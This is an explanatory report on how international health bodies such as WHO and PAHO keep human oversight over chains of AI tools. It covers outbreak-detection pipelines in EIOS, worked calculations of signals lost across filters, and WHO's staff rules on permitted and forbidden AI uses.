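# Human roles in international health bodies that use several AI tools

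## What international health bodies do and where AI enters their work

An international health body is an organisation of states, or one that acts across states, with a mandate in public health. The World Health Organization (WHO), a specialised agency of the United Nations founded in 1948, has an especially broad mandate. Its constitution makes it the "directing and coordinating authority on international health work", as quoted in KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization*. WHO and other international health bodies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to scan the news for outbreaks, translate, draft documents and summarise evidence. Under their guidance, human judgement must stay central to all of this work. Whether it does depends on how much the person who receives the combined output of several AI tools can still see and change.

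The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) is older than WHO. It began in 1902, after a yellow fever outbreak spread from Latin America to the United States, and now has 35 member states and 27 country offices. PAHO serves as WHO's regional office for the Americas, but it stresses in *Who we are and what we do* that it keeps its own constitution, legal personality and governing bodies. Health Policy Watch calls it an anomaly among WHO's six regional offices because it sets its own budget and makes its own decisions. A country can therefore leave WHO and stay in PAHO, as Argentina says it is doing. Whether a country has left WHO can itself be unclear. Sassmannshausen (2026) reported in *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina's Withdrawal From WHO* that WHO's assembly declined to recognise Argentina's withdrawal in May 2026, and that WHO does not treat the US exit as binding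 while the United States owes dues for 2024 and 2025. PAHO also issues its own guidance on AI.

Several other bodies work alongside these two. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) monitors infectious disease threats to the European Union. In May 2026 it brought international organisations and national institutes to Stockholm to discuss the use of AI in this monitoring, according to its *Strengthening public health intelligence through data analytics and artificial intelligence*. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) supports the development of vaccines against epidemic diseases. The UN agencies for telecommunications and intellectual property run a joint initiative with WHO on AI for health.

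### Their own work and their advice to others

International health bodies carry out some of their work through their own staff. One such task is epidemic intelligence, which means collecting, filtering and assessing information that may point to an outbreak or another health threat. Staff begin with signals, which are unverified news stories, rumours or laboratory reports that may indicate a real threat. WHO's EIOS system scans public sources for signals, and more than 110 member states use it, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*. PAHO publishes epidemiological alerts, updates and rapid risk assessments, which the Pan American Journal of Public Health's *PAHO/WHO Intelligence Briefs* (2026) turn into peer-reviewed reports. Staff at both organisations also write guidelines, translate documents and handle administrative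 work such as meetings, trip reports and briefing notes.

The rest is advice to governments and hospitals. WHO's main texts on AI include one on ethics and governance from 2021 and one on regulation from 2023, both of which appear in BioDiritto's *World Health Organization guidance on artificial intelligence for health* (2025). WHO's discussion paper *Artificial intelligence and evidence-informed policy* (2026) covers the use of AI in policy-making. PAHO offers ministries a test of their readiness for AI, described in its *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Public Health*. It also published a guide to writing instructions for language models, because health institutions increasingly use AI to draft alerts and put reports into plain language (PAHO, 2025). One principle in PAHO's *AI in Health* is that AI should be "human-supervised", with mechanisms for people to control and review automated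 decisions.

WHO can order its employees to check a machine's draft and discipline those who do not, but the same call for human oversight is only a recommendation when it appears in advice to states. Each ministry decides whether to pay for someone to do the checking.

### The kinds of AI in use

The simplest tools are classifiers and filters, which assign incoming text to topics or score its relevance. Germany's Robert Koch Institute is developing a filter with WHO for "noise", meaning articles of no use to a particular analyst. According to WHO's *Collaboration*, analysts annotate examples, an algorithm learns from them to score each new item's relevance, and users can filter their feed by that score. Anomaly detection works on counts and patterns instead of single items. ECDC's tool episomer tracks posts on the social network Bluesky by time, place and topic so that health teams can spot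 an unusual rise in talk of an infectious disease, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU disease-tracking tool scans social media to identify outbreaks*.

Machine translation and transcription change the form of information but, in principle, not its content. WHO employees may use approved translation tools for intranet pages, training materials and internal emails, according to a list of permitted uses that Pujari (2026) posted for staff. They must add a disclaimer when AI alone translated the text. They may also use an approved assistant, such as Microsoft's Copilot, to transcribe and summarise meetings (Pujari, 2026).

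Large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to produce or analyse text, write new documents. In May 2025, WHO's office for the Eastern Mediterranean launched the AIM Toolkit, which generates situation analyses and response plans for emergencies. HSE Review (2025) reported that the toolkit cuts the time needed to produce these documents from weeks to minutes. WHO says the toolkit reflects local constraints such as weak health systems and limited humanitarian access, though this is the developer's own assessment.

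Image readers classify pictures much as text classifiers sort text. PulseSatellite, a project of WHO and the UN's innovation lab Global Pulse, uses neural networks to map floods and the structures in refugee settlements from satellite images. Analysts still have to retrain the models when conditions on the ground change, which can take significant manual work, according to the project's entry in a directory from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

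The newest AI tools in this work are agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps without waiting for a person to request each one. In January 2026 the World Economic Forum (2026) announced that it would support CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine, a research platform that uses agents to estimate how an outbreak will develop and links data across a vaccine's life, from genomic surveillance to the application for approval. Slides by Morgan (2025), the head of WHO's Berlin hub for epidemic intelligence, include a knowledge graph (a map of linked facts) that agents help to build. Research prototypes go further. *EpiGuard* (2026) presents an outbreak-warning agent that monitors surveillance sources, merges new records with old ones and chooses a forecasting method based on how much evidence it has. Under the older approach in China, which the same paper describes, people choose the method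 in advance, software applies fixed thresholds and statistical models to case reports, and local staff then verify each warning.

These AI tools also form chains, in which each tool works on the output of the previous one. For example, a radio broadcast may be transcribed, translated, filtered and summarized before an epidemiologist reads any of it.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Most discussion of human oversight uses three terms that the High-Level Expert Group on AI presented together in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). PAHO's *AI-GUARD Tool* (2026), a checklist for health institutions considering an AI project, defines all three, citing the group. To see how they differ, suppose that software has picked up local reports of children with fever and bleeding in a border district and has drafted an alert to the health ministries of both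 countries.

With a human in the loop, an epidemiologist reads the draft alert and must approve it before it goes to any ministry. With a human on the loop, the alert goes out automatically after a set time, such as an hour, unless she stops it first. With a human in command, a named authority, such as the head of the emergencies department, keeps operational control and can switch off the alerting system at any time, for example after a week of false alarms. Because command applies to the whole system, it can be combined with either of the other arrangements. The epidemiologist can also override a single output by rejecting or rewriting an alert.

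The first two arrangements fail differently when nobody is paying attention. If the epidemiologist is asleep, being in the loop, where alerts need her approval, leaves a real outbreak unannounced, while being on the loop, where she can only step in to stop them, lets a false alert reach two governments.

Writers do not use the labels consistently. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) illustrate "human in command" with a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI's predictions of safety risks in a clinical trial. Under PAHO's definitions, that researcher is "in the loop". *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) is closer to common usage, in which people "on the loop" act mainly as supervisors and step in only when necessary. Because usage varies, an institution's statement that a human is in command does not make clear what that person can switch off.

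No one can review live AI interpretation before the audience hears it, because the tool translates a speaker's words while the speaker is still talking. WHO acknowledges this in its list for staff, and Pujari gives the lack of human review as a reason for caution. WHO therefore allows such tools only in internal meetings of its own workforce, and only under a contract with the supplier. People at WHO decide beforehand in which meetings mistakes would be tolerable.

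### Five conditions for a meaningful role

A person can occupy any of these positions and change nothing. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), reserves the phrase "meaningful" oversight for active involvement that improves the system's decisions, as opposed to "a merely procedural formality, or symbolic gesture". That is a sound definition, but it looks to results, and an institution has to design the job before it has any. A working test can instead ask whether the person has what the job requires. For the epidemiologist and her alert, there are five conditions:

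- Information: she can open the original reports and find out what the filter discarded, and does not depend on the machine's summary alone.
- Competence: she knows what is normal for that district in that season, and she knows how the software tends to go wrong.
- Time: she has long enough to look at the evidence before the decision falls due.
- Authority: she can hold, change or reject the alert, and her decision takes effect. Kandikatla and Radeljić describe authority as independence to question and challenge AI outputs, which adds that she should not suffer for using it.
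- Answerability: she has to explain her decision to someone, and the record shows which part of the outcome was hers.

A role is meaningful only if it meets all five conditions. Each is a matter of degree, and people will disagree about how much time or knowledge is enough, but it is usually easy to tell when a condition is missing altogether. Answerability without the other four is harmful. Kandikatla and Radeljić repeat a warning about a "moral crumple zone", in which clinicians and patients take the blame for failures that began in an opaque AI system.

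Two known hazards, automation bias and deskilling, bear on the test. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led the person to reject it, so a reviewer can make this mistake even when she has all the information she needs. Deskilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work that used to maintain or teach it. An institution whose staff were competent when it installed the tool may lack that competence five years later.

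The formal label guarantees little, as an invented case shows. A programme assistant at a regional office is covering the Sunday shift for an absent epidemiologist. Software has filtered the week's reports, translated them from a language she does not read and condensed each cluster into a paragraph with a recommendation. She has no access to the originals. She has two hours to clear 140 paragraphs, or about 51 seconds for each. One describes a cluster of fevers and recommends no alert. She can click "approve" or refer the item to a manager who will be back on Tuesday, but the recommendation stands until then. The whole unit shares one login, so nobody will ever ask her about the decision, and she clicks "approve".

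A person reviewed and approved the recommendation before anyone acted on it, so there was a human in the loop by PAHO's definition. But she met none of the five conditions. Meeting only one of them would not have helped much, and the organisation's records would have looked the same. With another hour, she would have read the same paragraph more slowly, and a trained epidemiologist in her place would still have had no originals to examine.

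### What people should keep: the main positions

People disagree about how to divide work between people and AI. WHO and PAHO hold that AI assists and people decide. WHO employees may have AI draft a briefing note, for instance, but according to Pujari they may not rely on the result without human oversight. Kandikatla and Radeljić, like PAHO in its checklist, would scale human control to the stakes, so that an internal memo gets a light check and a national outbreak-detection system a heavy one. A more radical view is that machines should take over whole tasks where they do them better, because a human reviewer may only add delay and error. Others want people to keep some routine work even where a machine is faster, because it teaches them the judgement that hard cases demand. That argument is stronger at an organisation like WHO, whose staff shrank by 22% in the first half of 2025. The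 most sceptical position is that human review alone is a weak safeguard. Green, whose 2022 critique Kandikatla and Radeljić quote, argues that people cannot perform the oversight that policies assign to them, that such policies lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms, and that institutions should carry the main burden instead. Much of the disagreement depends on how often people who check a machine's work catch its mistakes, and how often they make a correct answer wrong.

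## Several AI tools in front of one outbreak analyst

In outbreak detection, several tools select what an analyst sees before she starts work, and she can correct only what reaches her. The main example at WHO is Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), the name of both a system that scans public sources and the WHO-led initiative that runs it. WHO built the system with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In 2022 it took in about 80,000 articles a day, according to the Centre's *Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS)* (2022), and WHO has since put the daily figure in the hundreds of thousands. Reading 300,000 articles at ten seconds each would take more than 100 people a full eight-hour day, so some filtering by machine is unavoidable.

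WHO released version 2.0 to users at the end of September 2025 and officially launched it on 13 October. A year later, the number of member states using it had grown from more than 110 to over 125, alongside 30 regional and international organisations, according to allAfrica's *WHO Pandemic Hub Sets Ambitious Goal to Detect New Outbreaks* (2026). A fault in a shared component can therefore affect analysts in many countries at once.

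### From a broadcast to a tagged text

Suppose a community radio station in a Spanish-speaking country reports that twelve people are in hospital with severe diarrhoea after eating at a market. A nurse tells the reporter that she suspects *cólera*.

The report enters EIOS only if someone has added the station as a source. WHO reviews and adds sources together with users such as national health authorities, according to *The World Health Organization's public health intelligence activities during the COVID-19 pandemic*. But EIOS can also lose sources. ProMED, a long-established outbreak-reporting service, moved to paid subscriptions, and EIOS (2025) told users that its new posts no longer reached the system. In *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework*, Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues (2026) found that only 35 of the 56 sources that Germany's Robert Koch Institute followed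 through EIOS in 2023 were active. EIOS marked five of the others as inactive, but the remaining 16 had supplied nothing for months without being marked, so an analyst could not have told from the feed whether a region had no outbreaks to report or its source had stopped working.

Transcription and translation come next. WHO worked with the UN's technology office on turning radio into text, because radio reaches places with little internet access. Version 2.0 transcribes and translates radio channels automatically, according to WHO's launch announcement. People choose the stations, but nobody has to approve each transcript before the next tool uses it, so errors can carry over. For example, in Spanish *el cólera* is the disease and *la cólera* is anger, so a transcript that loses the article can lead a translation tool to choose the wrong meaning.

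EIOS then tags the text using more than 600 categories, such as diseases and public health measures, and matches place names to a geographical database, as *Epidemic intelligence data of Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, European Region, 2012 to 2022* describes. The categories depend on keyword rules that people write in many languages. In the first half of 2025, the EIOS team added categories for human metapneumovirus and carbon monoxide poisoning, among others, and translated keywords into Mongolian and Georgian. A report in a language that doesn't have keywords yet may go untagged, and an analyst who filters by disease would then not see it.

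WHO plans to add semantic search, which looks for meaning instead of exact words and might find the market story from the diarrhoea alone. EIOS (2025) also announced in its November newsletter that all user communities would move to a single category tree. That should make it easier for countries to share what they find, but any term left out of the tree will be unavailable to all of them.

### Scores, alerts and summaries

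The next group of tools determines what an analyst sees first. The Robert Koch Institute's noise filter makes irrelevant items less prominent but does not delete them. If the feed is long enough, the effect is nearly the same as deletion, because the analyst will not reach the bottom. What counts as noise also varies by country. For example, the institute uses high media interest in Germany as one of its criteria for selecting a signal, which would be an odd criterion to use in Bolivia.

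WHO's regional office for Africa already has a classifier of this kind, a browser extension that highlights likely alerts in EIOS (EIOS, September 2025 newsletter). The newsletter says it improves speed and accuracy but gives no figures. Highlighting is less intrusive than filtering because the other articles stay in view.

A recommender, under development at the Joint Research Centre, would score items by how users have treated similar ones. Anomaly detection would alert analysts to unusual changes, such as a sudden rise in reports from one place. Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi group does something similar with health statistics, ranking unusual values for people to review. A summariser condenses the text. WHO's *Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS) Strategy 2024-2026* (2025) describes items as "automatically categorized, translated and summarized", but WHO's project list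 includes summarising whole clusters of articles as work still to be done.

It is not entirely clear how many of these tools are now running. WHO wrote its project list before the launch and promised advanced AI features in later releases. At the launch, it announced the "latest AI-powered tools" for signal detection without naming them. The table below gives the status of each step as WHO last described it.

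| Step | Status | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | In use | Which sources to add or replace |
| Radio transcription and translation | In use since version 2.0 | Which stations to cover |
| Categorisation by keyword | In use | Categories, keywords and languages |
| Noise reduction | In development; a separate classifier runs in WHO's Africa office | Which examples count as noise, and whether to filter by score |
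| Relevance ranking by recommender | In development | Whether to use the scores |
| Anomaly alerts | In development | How unusual a change must be |
| Summaries | In use for single items; planned for clusters | Whether to open the original |

The Joint Research Centre's *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026) reports exploratory research in which AI helped to pull together scattered outbreak information faster than manual review. The Centre wants human oversight in place before anyone uses such tools in real surveillance.

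### The analyst, the country and the risk assessment

People still make most of the consequential decisions after the tools have finished. Martín-Sánchez and colleagues describe how, at the Robert Koch Institute, one officer screened the feed each weekday morning for events that were serious, unusual, likely to spread across borders or likely to bring travel or trade restrictions, and for events that had drawn German media interest. She checked each signal against official sources and made a first assessment of what it meant for Germany. Six officers and their team lead then decided at a daily meeting whether to report it to the health ministry.

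People also filter signals heavily. Between February and August 2023, the team reported 223 signals, and only 27 reached the weekly teleconference of Germany's federal and state epidemiologists.

Under the International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs cross-border health threats, WHO must ask a government to verify an unofficial report of a possible international emergency. The government has 24 hours to reply or at least acknowledge the request. Officials in the country find out whether the twelve patients exist and what the laboratory found. WHO staff then assess the risk, and only the Director-General can declare an international emergency. PAHO's AI-GUARD checklist also treats outbreak detection as a use that needs close human control. No EIOS component makes any of these decisions, but each decision starts from the reports that the components let through.

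The human steps take time. At the Robert Koch Institute, a signal typically took two days to get from the feed into a report, or one day excluding weekends and other off-duty days. A story that broke on Friday afternoon waited until Monday. WHO (2026) wants every country to be able, by 2030, to detect and understand new threats within 24 hours of their appearance. A team that works office hours will find it hard to meet that target without more staff or fewer checks.

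Evidence that the system helps is encouraging but indirect. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Korea's disease control agency found 425 events in 99,945 articles over five months. The agency spotted eight of them an average of 20 days before WHO officially listed them. Part of that lead is probably the time WHO needs to verify an event before listing it, so the comparison does not show that WHO's own analysts were 20 days behind. In *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (ICT&health, 2026), Etien Luc Koua, an official in WHO's Africa office, credits epidemic intelligence with cutting detection time from seven days to two. That figure covers the whole practice, including the work people do, and does not isolate the contribution of AI.

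### What five good filters lose

Now suppose that five tools stand in a row before the analyst and that each passes on 95% of the true signals it receives. Suppose also that their misses are independent, so that a signal which has survived one tool is neither more nor less likely to survive the next. Of 100 true signals, 95 remain after the first tool, about 90 after the second, 86 after the third, 81 after the fourth and 77 after the fifth:

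0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95^5 ≈ 0.77

Even a perfect analyst cannot recover the other 23, because she never sees them. If she catches 90% of what reaches her, she and the tools together find about 70 of the 100. Catching everything that reaches her would add fewer than eight, while improving each tool from 95% to 99% would add about 16.

The 95% is an assumption. Martín-Sánchez and colleagues point out that evaluations of EIOS are rare, and theirs compared sets of sources without measuring each tool. But the calculation shows why a good score for every component can be misleading. For 95 of the 100 signals to get through all five tools, each tool would have to pass about 99% of the signals it receives.

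How many signals get through depends heavily on whether the tools miss the same ones. Suppose each of the five tools, tested alone on all 100 signals, misses five. If they all miss the same five, 95 get through. If no two tools miss the same signal, they lose 25 in total and 75 get through. If their misses are independent, about 77 get through, which is close to the worst case.

Fewer signals are lost in total when the tools miss the same ones, but the losses are more concentrated. If the five missing signals are the only ones in a language that every tool handles badly, the system passes 95% of signals overall but none in that language. An average would not show this, so WHO would need to measure losses by language and region.

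One tool's error can also cause another's. Suppose the categoriser keeps 95% of true signals when the text is clean but only 50% when it is garbled. If transcription garbles one broadcast in five, the categoriser keeps 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50%, or 86%, of true signals, while a developer who tested it on clean newspaper text would have reported 95%.

Parallel sources can recover some of the signals that the tools lose. Suppose that laboratories report half of all true signals directly to the analyst, independently of the media. They then supply about half of the 23 lost signals, which raises the total from 77 to about 89. Overlap between the laboratories' misses and the tools' misses can only reduce this gain. A remote district, for example, may have neither a laboratory nor a radio station in EIOS. If the laboratories detect only outbreaks that the tools also let through, the total stays at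 77.

An outbreak may also produce several articles. If three reports each have an independent 77% chance of getting through, at least one will get through about 99% of the time. This estimate is optimistic because news outlets copy each other, so one missing keyword can stop every copy. There may also be only one report on the first day, which is the report early warning is meant to catch.

The test in Germany allows a rough comparison between widening a feed and adding a different channel. For two weeks in July 2023, the officer on duty screened the usual 56 sources while an evaluator screened a wider feed of more than 1,000. The team reported 20 signals. The narrow feed had carried 15 of them by the day of screening, in 1,138 articles. The wide feed had carried 16, typically half a day sooner, in 35,546 articles. The other four came from a handful of restricted official channels, such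 as the EU's early warning system, compared with the one additional signal gained from 34,408 more articles in the wide feed.

Twenty signals is a small sample. It includes only signals that the team reported, so it leaves out any outbreak that every channel missed.

### Checking what the tools discard

The direct way to learn about such losses is to have someone read a random sample of the items the tools discarded. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 discarded items is a true signal and that a person checks 300 a day. She can expect to find about one signal a month, and at 20 seconds an item, the checking takes her 100 minutes a day.

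The check is more useful for measuring how often the tools discard true signals than for recovering them. If the tools discard 200,000 items a day, they lose 20 true signals daily, and she recovers only about one in every 670. But after a year she will have read almost 110,000 items and found about 11 signals, enough to put the true rate somewhere between 0.5 and 1.8 per 10,000. A single month is too short to estimate the rate. Even if it never changed, she would find no signals in about four months out of ten, so a manager would be mistaken to take an empty month as proof that the filters were safe.

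The real rate could also be lower than 1 in 10,000. If the discarded items were like the additional articles in the German test, which had one new signal in 34,408, she would find a signal about every four months.

Targeted sampling finds more missed signals than random sampling. The checker can draw items that scored just below the noise filter's threshold, broadcasts with poor audio, texts in languages with few keywords, or reports from districts that have been silent for unusually long. If 1 in 500 of those is a true signal, 200 checks a day find about 12 a month. The remaining 100 checks should stay random, because a targeted sample finds only the failures that somebody already suspects and cannot by itself give the overall rate of loss.

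The checker also needs the original article or recording. If she reads the same faulty translation that led a tool to discard the item, she will probably discard it too. A team in Berlin or Washington cannot read every language in its sample, but EIOS has a community of more than 4,000 experts and could send a Georgian item to one of its users in Georgia.

### What a summary hides and what a recommender repeats

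Access to the original matters just as much for items that do get through. Suppose that in the market story, the translation tool renders *cólera* as "anger" instead of "cholera". In the English text, a nurse now suspects anger at the market, and twelve people are in hospital with severe diarrhoea. That makes little sense, so an analyst who read it would probably check the Spanish. But a summariser tends to produce fluent text from whatever it receives, and it might write that twelve people needed hospital care after unrest at a market. Because that sentence is plausible and leaves out the diarrhoea, the analyst has no reason to open the item.

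Each tool did roughly what its makers intended with the input it had. The rough translation contained a visible clue to its error, but the summary left that clue out. A test that compares the summary only with the English translation would miss the translation error.

EIOS could preserve some of these clues by showing the original sentence beside the summary and flagging disagreements. For example, if the keyword rules run on the Spanish text, the item may carry a cholera tag above a summary about unrest, which is a good reason to send it to a Spanish speaker. The original also contains details that a short summary is likely to omit, such as a closed clinic or people's reluctance to seek care. *Contextual Insights for Infectious Pathogen Surveillance* (2026) similarly argues that surveillance systems focused on cases often overlook community behaviour and the capacity of the health system.

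The planned recommender would learn what is interesting from analysts' actions, but analysts act only on what they notice, and the ranking would increasingly determine what they notice. For example, two regions might have equal numbers of true signals, but analysts give region A 60% of their clicks because they know it better. If the recommender divides the top of the feed in proportion to past clicks, the 60–40 split will continue with no epidemiological reason for it.

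A ranking can also widen the gap, because people read from the top. Suppose each region's share of attention is proportional to the square of its past clicks. The split is 69–31 after one round of training, 84–16 after two and 96–4 after three, even though Region B still has half the outbreaks. The recommender would appear to be improving, because analysts would click increasingly often on the items it placed first.

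WHO wants the scores to draw on the work of users in all communities. A small team, such as the four people who use EIOS at the relief organisation Samaritan's Purse, could then benefit from the work of much larger teams, but it would also inherit their blind spots. Analysts in different countries now apply their own filters to the same pool of articles, so one may notice what another has missed. A shared ranking would make their feeds more alike, and they would be more likely to miss the same things.

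Training the recommender on signals that countries later confirmed, instead of on clicks, would remove only some of the bias, because nobody asks a country to confirm a report that no one has read. The recommender also needs examples that it did not select. The 100 random items in the daily check would supply these if the developers feed the results back into training and hide the recommender's scores from the person doing the checking.

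## AI assists and people decide: the rules for staff at WHO and PAHO

WHO and PAHO both take the position that AI assists and people decide. This suits office work, where the employee usually starts the tool herself, unlike in outbreak detection. If she asks an AI assistant to draft a report on a trip she has just made, she can correct the draft from memory. The organisations' practical reasons are that language models invent facts and references and miss cultural meanings, and that a mistake under WHO's name can mislead the public or cause legal trouble. The position also follows from WHO's 2021 ethical principles, under which people should stay in control of medical decisions.

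### WHO's information note

WHO's main rules for its own workforce are in Information Note 09/2025 of 27 February 2025, which replaced a note from 2023. The central rule is that AI should "assist, not replace, human judgment". Staff must use approved tools, protect WHO's data, disclose their use of AI and cross-check its output. According to WHO's *Guidance on using Artificial Intelligence in the workplace* (2025), the note covers employees and contractors, and applies to both WHO devices and personal devices used for work.

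WHO engaged consultants and other non-staff workers 9,937 times in 2025, according to *The Machine in Geneva's Basement*, an opinion article by a former WHO official (Hossain, 2026). An outside firm that uses AI on a WHO campaign must tell WHO, and must state in the finished product what it used AI for. Pujari gives this as a separate case in the list for staff.

The approved tools mainly address the risk to data. Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which anyone with a WHO account can use, runs inside WHO's Microsoft environment. It can open only files the user already has permission to see, and WHO says that no outside model trains on what staff type. A fuller version built into Word, Excel and Outlook costs $15 a month. These protections don't make the output more accurate. Drafts from approved tools can contain invented references, as drafts from public tools can, and only the rule on cross-checking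 addresses that risk.

In January 2026, WHO (2026) announced "Version 2" of its guidelines to staff. This is probably the February 2025 note, since WHO had put that note on its AI portal only eight days earlier, and it was already the second version, after one from 2023. WHO does not appear to have replaced it since. WHO said it updated the guidelines because of the spread of "Bring Your Own AI", meaning that staff were doing their work with public tools that nobody at WHO had vetted.

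### Where the line falls

The note is general, so WHO also gives staff a list of more than 40 cases, each pairing a permitted use with a forbidden one. WHO (2026) covers drafting and data analysis in it, and WHO (2026) covers most other office work. These are the main entries:

| Work | Allowed | Not allowed | WHO's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | First drafts of trip reports, briefing notes and talking points, for a person to review and improve | Relying on AI content alone | Human oversight ensures accuracy and avoids bias |
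| Internal translation | Tools under a WHO contract, with a disclaimer if only AI translated the text | Tools without such a contract | Miscommunication, legal problems, damage to reputation |
| External translation | The same tools, if WHO's translation team reviews and approves the text | Use without that approval | The same |
| Live interpretation | Internal meetings, with a disclaimer; external meetings, with supervision and editing | Untested tools in external meetings | Nobody can review speech before the audience hears it |
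| Meeting notes | Transcripts and summaries from approved tools | Unapproved tools | Exposure of sensitive information |
| Invoices and data entry | Automating repetitive tasks | Automating tasks that need human judgement or oversight | Complex tasks need judgement |
| Scheduling | Automating calendars | Automating performance reviews | Subjective tasks need judgement |

By a rough count, a third of the prohibitions on the full list deal with missing human review or judgement. Most of the others deal with confidential data, consent, unapproved tools or faked images. For example, Pujari says staff may not use the transcription services Otter.ai and Fireflies.ai at meetings WHO hosts. If another organisation hosts the meeting, it may use any tool, as long as WHO's participants treat everything they say as public.

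Whether a translation needs the translation team's approval depends on its audience. Governing-body documents need it, and internal emails do not. This is a sensible way to ration translators' time, but whether a document is internal is a poor guide to how much harm a mistake could do. WHO counts training materials as internal, and a mistranslated instruction on protective clothing in a training handout could do more harm than a clumsy sentence in a published speech.

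WHO also lets staff ask AI for a critical analysis of a plan, or for risks that nobody has yet considered, provided they do not rely on the answer alone. An employee who lists the risks herself first can compare her list with the AI's. If she asks the AI first, which the rule also permits, its list may limit the risks she considers.

### Which tasks need judgement

In two of the entries, WHO forbids staff to automate tasks "that require human judgment or oversight". It gives performance reviews as an example in the entry on scheduling, but gives no example in the entry on invoices. WHO's reasons do not make clear which tasks require human judgment or oversight, because it says that people are needed for "complex" tasks in one entry and for "subjective" tasks in the other. Matching 300 invoices in six currencies to their purchase orders is complex, but each match is right or wrong. WHO allows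 staff to automate the decision about whose meeting to move, which is simple but subjective.

Suppose a supplier bills a country office for twelve refrigerators when the office ordered ten. Software can find the mismatch, but a person should probably decide whether the supplier made a mistake, a colleague changed the order by phone, or someone is committing fraud. Most mismatches are much smaller, though, and if the finance team sets the software to pass any invoice within 2% of the order, nobody will look at those invoices. The team used its judgement when it chose 2%, but WHO's rule does not make clear whether that is enough.

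The ban on automating performance reviews is clearer, but a manager can still use AI in a review without breaking it. WHO forbids staff to use AI on employees' performance data without the employees' consent, which implies that staff may do so if the employees agree. A manager could therefore ask Copilot to summarise an employee's year, read the summary and write the review herself. She would have made the decision, but based partly on what the summary included. Consent is also a weak protection when the employee's boss is asking for it.

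The entry on procurement mistakenly lists the same activity, managing suppliers and automating purchases, as both allowed and forbidden. It was presumably meant to forbid negotiating contracts without human oversight, because those words appear where the explanation should be. Someone deciding whether to automate a tender should not have to work this out.

A list of forbidden actions would be clearer than a rule based on a quality of the task. The Geneva Learning Foundation, a non-profit that runs learning programmes for health and humanitarian workers, has such a list for its own AI assistant. The assistant may not sign agreements, approve budgets or change data in the foundation's systems, and a person must review any message before the assistant sends it outside the organisation. An IT department can enforce most of these limits by withholding access, but it can't set software to block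 "tasks that require human judgment". The foundation has only just introduced its assistant and has no results to report. Its limits also don't address influence, since an AI can shape a budget it can't approve. Still, WHO could adopt similar limits for payments and contracts while keeping its broader rule.

### Uses that nobody reviews

WHO does not require human review of AI-only translation or live interpretation. It requires a disclaimer instead, which for interpretation can be an announcement, a message in the chat or a line in the invitation. The disclaimer warns people about possible errors, but it leaves the checking to those least able to do it. Someone who reads the French version of an email because she doesn't know English cannot tell which sentences are wrong, even if she knows that some may be.

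For meetings with outsiders, WHO (2026) also requires staff to check with its chief interpreter, use a tool that its language specialists have tested, and provide "supervision and editing". Yet the reason given in the same entry is that simultaneous interpretation prevents human review. These are compatible if supervision means that an interpreter listens and steps in when the tool makes a mistake, which puts the interpreter on the loop. A delegate will already have heard the mistake by then, so testing the tool beforehand is probably the more valuable safeguard.

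WHO attaches short reminders from its guidance to each case, but "Cross-check the output" oddly appears under scheduling and not under invoices or meeting notes. The information note's general rule still applies to all three, but an employee who looks up only the entry for her task will not see it. This matters for meeting notes because they become the record of what people agreed. People usually notice a calendar error as soon as somebody misses a meeting, but an error in the minutes may go unnoticed until two offices disagree about a commitment months later.

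The entry on outbreak detection also lacks the reminder to cross-check, and forbids only tracking individuals without their consent. WHO's analysts do check signals, so practice is stricter than the list. WHO allows virtual assistants such as its own S.A.R.A.H. to give health information to the public, but not medical advice that no professional has verified. Because these assistants reply immediately, people cannot approve each answer first. They have to decide in advance what the assistants may discuss and then review a sample of the conversations.

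### The cost of checking everything

If an employee uses AI for 20 emails, summaries and drafts a day and spends three minutes checking each one, the checking takes an hour, or an eighth of an eight-hour day. She still gains 40 minutes a day if AI saves her five minutes on each item before checking, but she loses 20 minutes if it saves her only two.

If everyone at WHO spent that hour checking each day, the work would equal that of about 1,070 full-time employees, based on the headcount of 8,569 that Hossain gives for the end of 2025. This is an upper bound, since few people will have 20 outputs every day. The number of people available to check is also falling. Hossain's figures, taken from WHO's staffing tables, show that headcount fell 9% during 2025, from 9,457, and he expects further cuts in 2026.

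Three minutes is also an average, and the time needed varies widely. The employee may need only two minutes to check the draft of her own trip report, because she already knows what happened. But to find out whether a summary of a 40-page document she has not read omits something important, she has to read the document, which takes 80 minutes at two minutes a page and makes the summary unnecessary. For most documents, checking a few figures and reading the conclusions is a reasonable compromise, but a manager should not mistake this spot check for a full review.

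The rule that AI only assists is therefore easiest to follow where employees could have done the work themselves, and hardest where they turned to AI because they lacked the time or knowledge. WHO's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports "measurable time savings" from early use but gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether staff still save time after checking the output. One way to limit the time spent checking is to review low-stakes work lightly, which is the purpose of the lowest tier in PAHO's AI-GUARD checklist.

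### PAHO's guide to prompts

PAHO tries to reduce the need for correction by improving the instructions, or prompts, that people give to a language model. *AI prompt design for public health*, which PAHO published in October 2025 for health workers across the Americas, recommends that a prompt state its purpose, audience, format and tone and give the necessary background. For example, the prompt "Create an announcement about dengue" tends to produce a generic sentence about avoiding mosquito bites. PAHO's improved version specifies three sentences for radio in rural Central America, in plain language and a reassuring tone.

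Under the guide, qualified staff must review and validate every output before publication. They should check its facts against current evidence and look for invented content, wrong references and cultural misreadings. Institutions should also treat prompts as "living protocols", like a laboratory's standard procedures, and specify when staff may use a prompt, what it must contain, which checks follow and who is responsible for them. Tested prompts go into a shared library with notes on how to adapt them and a history of changes. PAHO advises testing prompts separately in each language, because one that works in English may work badly in Haitian Creole.

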